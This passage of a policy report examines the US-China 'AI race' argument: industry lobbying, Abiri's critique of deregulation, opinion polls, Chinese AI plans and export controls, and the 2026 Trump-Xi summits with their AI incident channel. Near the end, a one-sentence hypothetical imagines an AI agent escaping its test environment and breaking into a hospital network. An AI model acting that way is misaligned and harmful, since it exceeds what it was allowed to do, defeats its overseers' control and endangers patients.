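Companies have also used the argument outside formal submissions. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon agreement in 2022. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority.

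Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

None of this measures how much the companies influenced policy. The administration adopted several of their requests in the Action Plan, but it may have wanted those measures anyway. Personal connections could matter more than written submissions. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

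### The "Mutually Assured Deregulation" critique

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a security competition and asks whether removing safety rules would help a country win it. He calls the belief that it would the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, every extra month of speed adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. Abiri identifies three premises behind this belief and rejects them all.

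Abiri argues that deregulation does not produce a lasting lead, because AI capabilities spread too quickly. He cites Stanford data showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He says it makes no sense to give up safeguards permanently for an advantage that disappears within months.

In Stanford's later data, the gap had not narrowed further. Abiri is right that no single model stays ahead for long, but a country can keep its lead through successive models that each lead only briefly, as the United States has.

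Abiri answers the claim that regulation slows innovation by arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the evidence comes from environmental regulation, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also credits environmental standards with helping to create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD.

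This evidence applies to AI only by analogy, and a cost that is small for a car maker could matter more in a close contest. The premise could be true of only some rules. Raschka estimated in early December that the best open-weight Chinese model was 93 days behind the closed frontier. An approval process that delayed each American release by 30 days would use up almost a third of that gap, while publishing a safety framework would use up almost none. A delayed release does not stop the developer from working on the next model, so the delay may reduce the company's sales more than the country's technical lead.

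Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation" disputes the claim that developing AI faster makes a country safer. In the near term, it argues, weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, which only a few state laboratories could once make. In the long term, countries racing to AGI may deploy systems they cannot control. If every country tries to become safer by going faster, all of them become less safe. The title alludes to "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War doctrine of nuclear deterrence.

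If capabilities spread within months, as Abiri argues in answer to the first premise, safeguards on American models also protect people for only months, because attackers can switch to an unregulated foreign model. National rules would still help during that time, and they would reduce the risk of an American company losing control of its own system. But lasting protection against misuse would need similar rules in other countries. Abiri complains that race arguments have reduced international agreements to statements of principle, so he has reason to want stronger agreements.

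Defenders of a lead reply that even a short one is useful for security. In cybersecurity, Chinese labs took about five months to follow Mythos Preview with a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Abiri could point to how quickly the ability spread, but a defender of the lead could answer that American companies and agencies had those months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers could exploit them with a Chinese open-weight model. The time was valuable only if they used it, and an unregulated developer has less obligation to help them do so.

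The other reply is that a country that slows down alone loses its lead. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that the survival of the free world is at stake. He later started an investment fund that holds shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. If superintelligence could give one country lasting control, the risk of losing the lead is a serious objection to a unilateral pause.

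The race argument is a much weaker objection to incident reports, audits or security requirements, which are closer to what Abiri proposes, because a developer can meet them while continuing to build. Protecting a model's weights from theft even helps to preserve a lead. The two sides disagree most about rules that would stop or delay a frontier model. Whether the objection holds in that case depends on how dangerous the model is and whether China would accept a similar limit.

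### What Americans think

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, though many do not feel strongly about it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, and another 34% said somewhat important. Among Republicans, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead and 33% were not sure. Warnings that the United States could lose its lead may therefore have little effect on people who think China is already ahead.

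People who want the United States to lead in AI also tend to want rules for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership at least 6 out of 10. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% in the same survey gave at least a 6 to monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems. More respondents trusted multinational or public-private partnerships to manage such systems than trusted the US government or private firms.

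Some polls have asked people to choose between safety and speed:

- Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred speed. Gallup's partner was a group that Schmidt founded after his commission closed.
- In a Fox News poll of registered voters that Balara (2025) reported, about eight in ten favoured careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
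- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The published summary gives no percentage.
- Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents artists who want protection from AI companies and so has an interest in the result.

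Support for caution was about the same in the Gallup poll, whose published question did not mention China, as in the Fox News poll, whose question did. This is only weak evidence that the race argument changes few minds, because the polls used different samples and questions. Forced-choice questions also give no option to people who think a country can regulate AI and still lead.

An experiment can test the race argument better by giving randomly chosen people different messages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random, in seven countries including the United States. People in every country preferred safety to innovation on average. The experiment varied the policies but not the reasons given for them, so it did not test the race argument.

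The closest test is an older one from GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Researchers told all respondents that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article arguing either that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China or that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The call to stay ahead had little effect, as did a version of the warning that quoted Stephen Hawking. A similar version quoting Elon Musk reduced agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%.

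The researchers asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not about rules for American companies. They also mentioned an arms race to everyone, including the comparison group, so they could not measure the effect of the idea itself. There appears to be no good experiment in which some Americans see the race argument, others do not, and researchers compare the two groups' support for regulating AI at home.

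## Race language in Chinese AI policy and at the 2026 summits

American arguments about an AI race usually assume that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes this, arguing that the story of China racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations with ties to the United States. He still considers the theory behind the story plausible. Amadori and colleagues quote his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, in which he accepts that AI could plausibly let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely one day.

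He makes a claim about who tells the story and also says the story is false. American officials and companies could have spread it for their own reasons and still be right about China. The writings and actions of Chinese leaders and companies are a better test of whether it is true.

### What Chinese plans aim for

Racing to build AGI first is different from seeking leadership or self-reliance. Only one country can be the first to build AGI. A state that seeks leadership wants a high rank in research, industry or standards, which it can lose and regain. One that seeks self-reliance wants to keep working if foreign suppliers cut it off, and more than one country can achieve this.

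The 2017 plan contains the most race-like language. American Affairs quotes its goal to "build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI", which shows that the State Council cared about timing. But the plan's main goal, to make China the leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, is a rank among countries, with no endpoint at which one of them wins for good. The State Council also wrote the plan more than five years before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic in politics.

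The AI Plus directive of August 2025 is the best documentary evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. It came a month after the White House declared a race for global dominance, yet it mentions neither competition nor the United States. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan returned to more combative language in March 2026, with a call to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". This goal concerns the use of AI in industry. A country that led in this area would have better factories and more customers, but its rivals could keep competing. The plan also refers to "general AI", but the Chinese term is ambiguous.

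American Affairs warns against taking these documents at face value, and a government would not reveal a secret project in a directive about factories and hospitals. But Beijing usually mobilises local officials through public signals, and it has given them none about reaching superintelligence first. A project confined to a few laboratories would not need such signals, so their absence is better evidence against a national mobilisation than against a small programme.

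Some Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Zhipu, want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made it the company's primary objective. Other Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. A third group, which American Affairs considers perhaps the most influential, treats AI much like electricity. Kai-Fu Lee, who popularised this view in a 2018 book, thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not chosen between these paths, and sees new signs that party officials take superintelligence seriously.

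Chinese companies' chip purchases also fit a policy of self-reliance better than a race for AGI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most powerful chip that China may buy under licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. A country racing for AGI should buy the best foreign chips now and replace them later. But Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, so low orders may understate how much advanced computing power they use.

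American institutions have used race language much more explicitly. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and they quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" None of the three Chinese plans contains similar language.

Chinese state media do use the language of a race. In July 2026, according to Asia Times, state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the global AI race. As evidence, they cited China's AI partnerships with 28 countries, which are a measure of influence rather than of progress towards superintelligence.

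Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim therefore holds up well for Chinese national policy, whose published aims are leadership, wide use and self-reliance. But "almost entirely" is too strong if the story includes what Chinese companies say about AGI, because those statements came from China rather than from American commentators.

### How officials and the public discussed DeepSeek

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) summarise a study of how people in the US and China talked about the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They compared four sets of texts from the months after its release in January 2025: US government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked for the stories each group told about physical things such as chips, data centres and files of model weights,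 and grouped those stories under sovereignty, scale and openness.

The Nvidia chips that DeepSeek used to train R1 were H800s, a reduced version made for sale in China under the American export rules. The four groups interpreted them differently:

| | Officials and state media | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The chip is a chokepoint that leaks | The chip matters for Nvidia's share price |
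| China | The chip is a blockade that failed | China still depends on Nvidia's software |

A US House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around export controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet presented the same hardware as proof that controls could not hold China back. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated DeepSeek but were less triumphant than the state media, pointing out that it still ran on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Reddit users were more interested in the stock market, where Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion in value in a day.

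Both governments also continued to believe in large-scale computing, although the Chinese model R1 had needed far less computing power than people assumed its American rivals used. US officials treated R1 as a reason to produce more energy and build data centres faster.

Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. They call this cycle "discursive-material articulation". It resembles the way belief in a race can be self-fulfilling, but it can operate within one country without any response from the other.

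The study also counts against the strongest version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. Xinhua, China's official news agency, celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead of the United States. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Officials in Washington treated the model as a warning and Chinese state media treated it as a victory, so both were judging which country was ahead, though neither account depended on China racing for superintelligence.

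Liu and Widder conclude that the race is not simply a fact that commentators describe. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that people gave the same chip very different meanings. It does not rule out competition between the countries or show that race language caused any particular budget. Reddit and Zhihu users are not typical of either population, and Chinese censorship affects what appears on Zhihu. DeepSeek was also an unusually dramatic case, so comparing reactions to an ordinary model release might reveal much less talk of winning.

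### Did American pressure change Chinese policy?

Even if China is not racing for superintelligence, American attempts to slow it down could push its policy in that direction. The main evidence on how China responded comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which combines policy documents with data on model releases, computer code, research papers and patents.

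Beijing supported open technology before the chip controls of October 2022. Its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and its Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities. The controls therefore cannot have created China's support for openness, though they may have strengthened it. The United States had also adopted policies in favour of open-source AI before the controls.

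To test for a stronger response, the researchers counted "forks" on GitHub. A developer who forks a project makes a separate copy of it to use or modify. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project. For projects associated with the United States, they rose by 0.012. The difference is

*0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131 forks per project per week*

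For every 1,000 projects, that means 143 extra forks a week on the Chinese side and 12 on the American side. The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced computing power. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more work into methods that save computing power, such as compressing models or running them on small devices.

Subtracting the American increase removes influences that affected both countries equally, such as worldwide interest in language models, but not influences specific to China, such as new city subsidies for open-source developers. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim to have proved a cause. A fork is also a weak sign of serious use, since copying a project takes one click.

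The mechanism they propose is plausible. A Chinese company that relies on a closed American model can lose access overnight, but it can keep running an open model that it has already downloaded. Huawei lost access in a similar way when American restrictions cut it off from parts of Google's Android phone system, and it then supported the development of an open operating system that it and others could build on. Among AI companies, Z.ai and Moonshot moved from a mix of open and closed models towards openness. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for open-source development and sharing at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

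Similarly, Jin and colleagues find self-reliance among the national priorities of the Five-Year Plan that began in 2016, six years before the main chip controls. The controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to pursue it, because buying foreign chips had become unreliable as well as politically unwelcome. Chinese commentators argued in Asia Times that further curbs would only push companies towards self-sufficiency. However, they have an interest in persuading Washington that its controls are useless, and Bessent thinks Chinese chips are still many years behind. The controls may have both increased China's determination and slowed its progress.

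Most recently, on 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. In the draft, the government exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

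These proposals adopt an American tool, but their timing alone does not show that they are retaliation. Officials had reportedly been restricting travel by DeepSeek's staff since 2025, which suggests that Beijing already wanted to keep valuable knowledge at home. The exemptions fit a policy of spreading Chinese models around the world better than they fit a race for AGI, in which a government would want to hide its best work. But even a simplified licence would give officials a legal means of stopping a model's release if Beijing later decided that the model was too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

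American pressure seems to have changed the urgency of Chinese policy more than its aims. Openness, self-reliance and leadership were all official goals before 2022. There is no sign yet that the controls have led Beijing to replace them with a race for superintelligence, though the October proposals would make secrecy easier if it did.

### From Beijing to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they discussed AI regulation and agreed on "strategic stability" between their countries. Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the term, which Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity". Washington advertised practical deals and Beijing a doctrine.

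Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The AI talks planned around the visit were the Trump administration's first, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House published the American list of outcomes in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

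| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency contact | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue match in substance but use different names for the technology. Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems far more capable than people. The Chinese text does not support taking the dialogue's title as proof that both governments are now focused on superintelligence, though an American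 reader could easily take it that way.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent that an American company was testing escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. A quick call could prevent them from retaliating, but only if the company knew what its agent had done, told its government and allowed officials to admit it to China.

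The Chinese text adds that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthrough at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### The Shenzhen meeting

The two leaders met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a regional economic summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting amid new friction over chips. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on overseas data centres three days earlier.

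Accounts of what the US and Chinese leaders agreed on AI differ considerably. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they would establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, not an official source, and its summary does not list any guardrails.

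The Chinese accounts are more modest. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the countries communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but this was not a joint commitment. Xinhua does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Its longer Chinese-language account uses the term "super intelligence" once, when reporting that Trump wanted more cooperation in agriculture, energy and super intelligence. Neither version mentions guardrails, military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

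The claim of a military agreement comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that it was one of the trip's main achievements. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The two versions differ, for example, when an officer launches a fleet of drones that then choose their own targets. The second version might allow this because a human was involved in starting the operation, but the first would not, because choosing a target is also a military decision. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with both, but it concerns AI in general and sets no rule for armed forces.

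The idea has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, including conventional strikes. It would also be harder to check, because a hurried reviewer can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

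### Can rivals that want to win still limit risk?

Bessent argued in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the military understanding, which he said had nothing to do with competition. This is reasonable for the measures discussed so far, because a government can answer an emergency call, or require an officer to approve a strike, without delaying its next model. Both countries also lose if a misunderstood accident leads to a conflict, so each has a selfish reason to cooperate.

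Race language has not prevented China and the United States from talking about shared dangers. The September agreement is the firmer evidence, because both governments published it in nearly the same terms. They reached it while American chip controls were in force and Trump was still talking about winning. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rule, though analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the rule to test the improvement in relations.

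Limits that slow AI development would be a much harder test. Neither government has publicly offered to cap the computing power used for training, delay a dangerous model or let the other side inspect its data centres. Such limits are also difficult to verify. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore agree to the same limit in good faith and still disagree about who was ahead or whether the other had broken it.

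Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after messages between them had travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline helped them clear up misunderstandings, but they kept building nuclear weapons for decades and needed separate treaties to limit them. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel but not on limits to AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could decide which incidents the channel should be used for.
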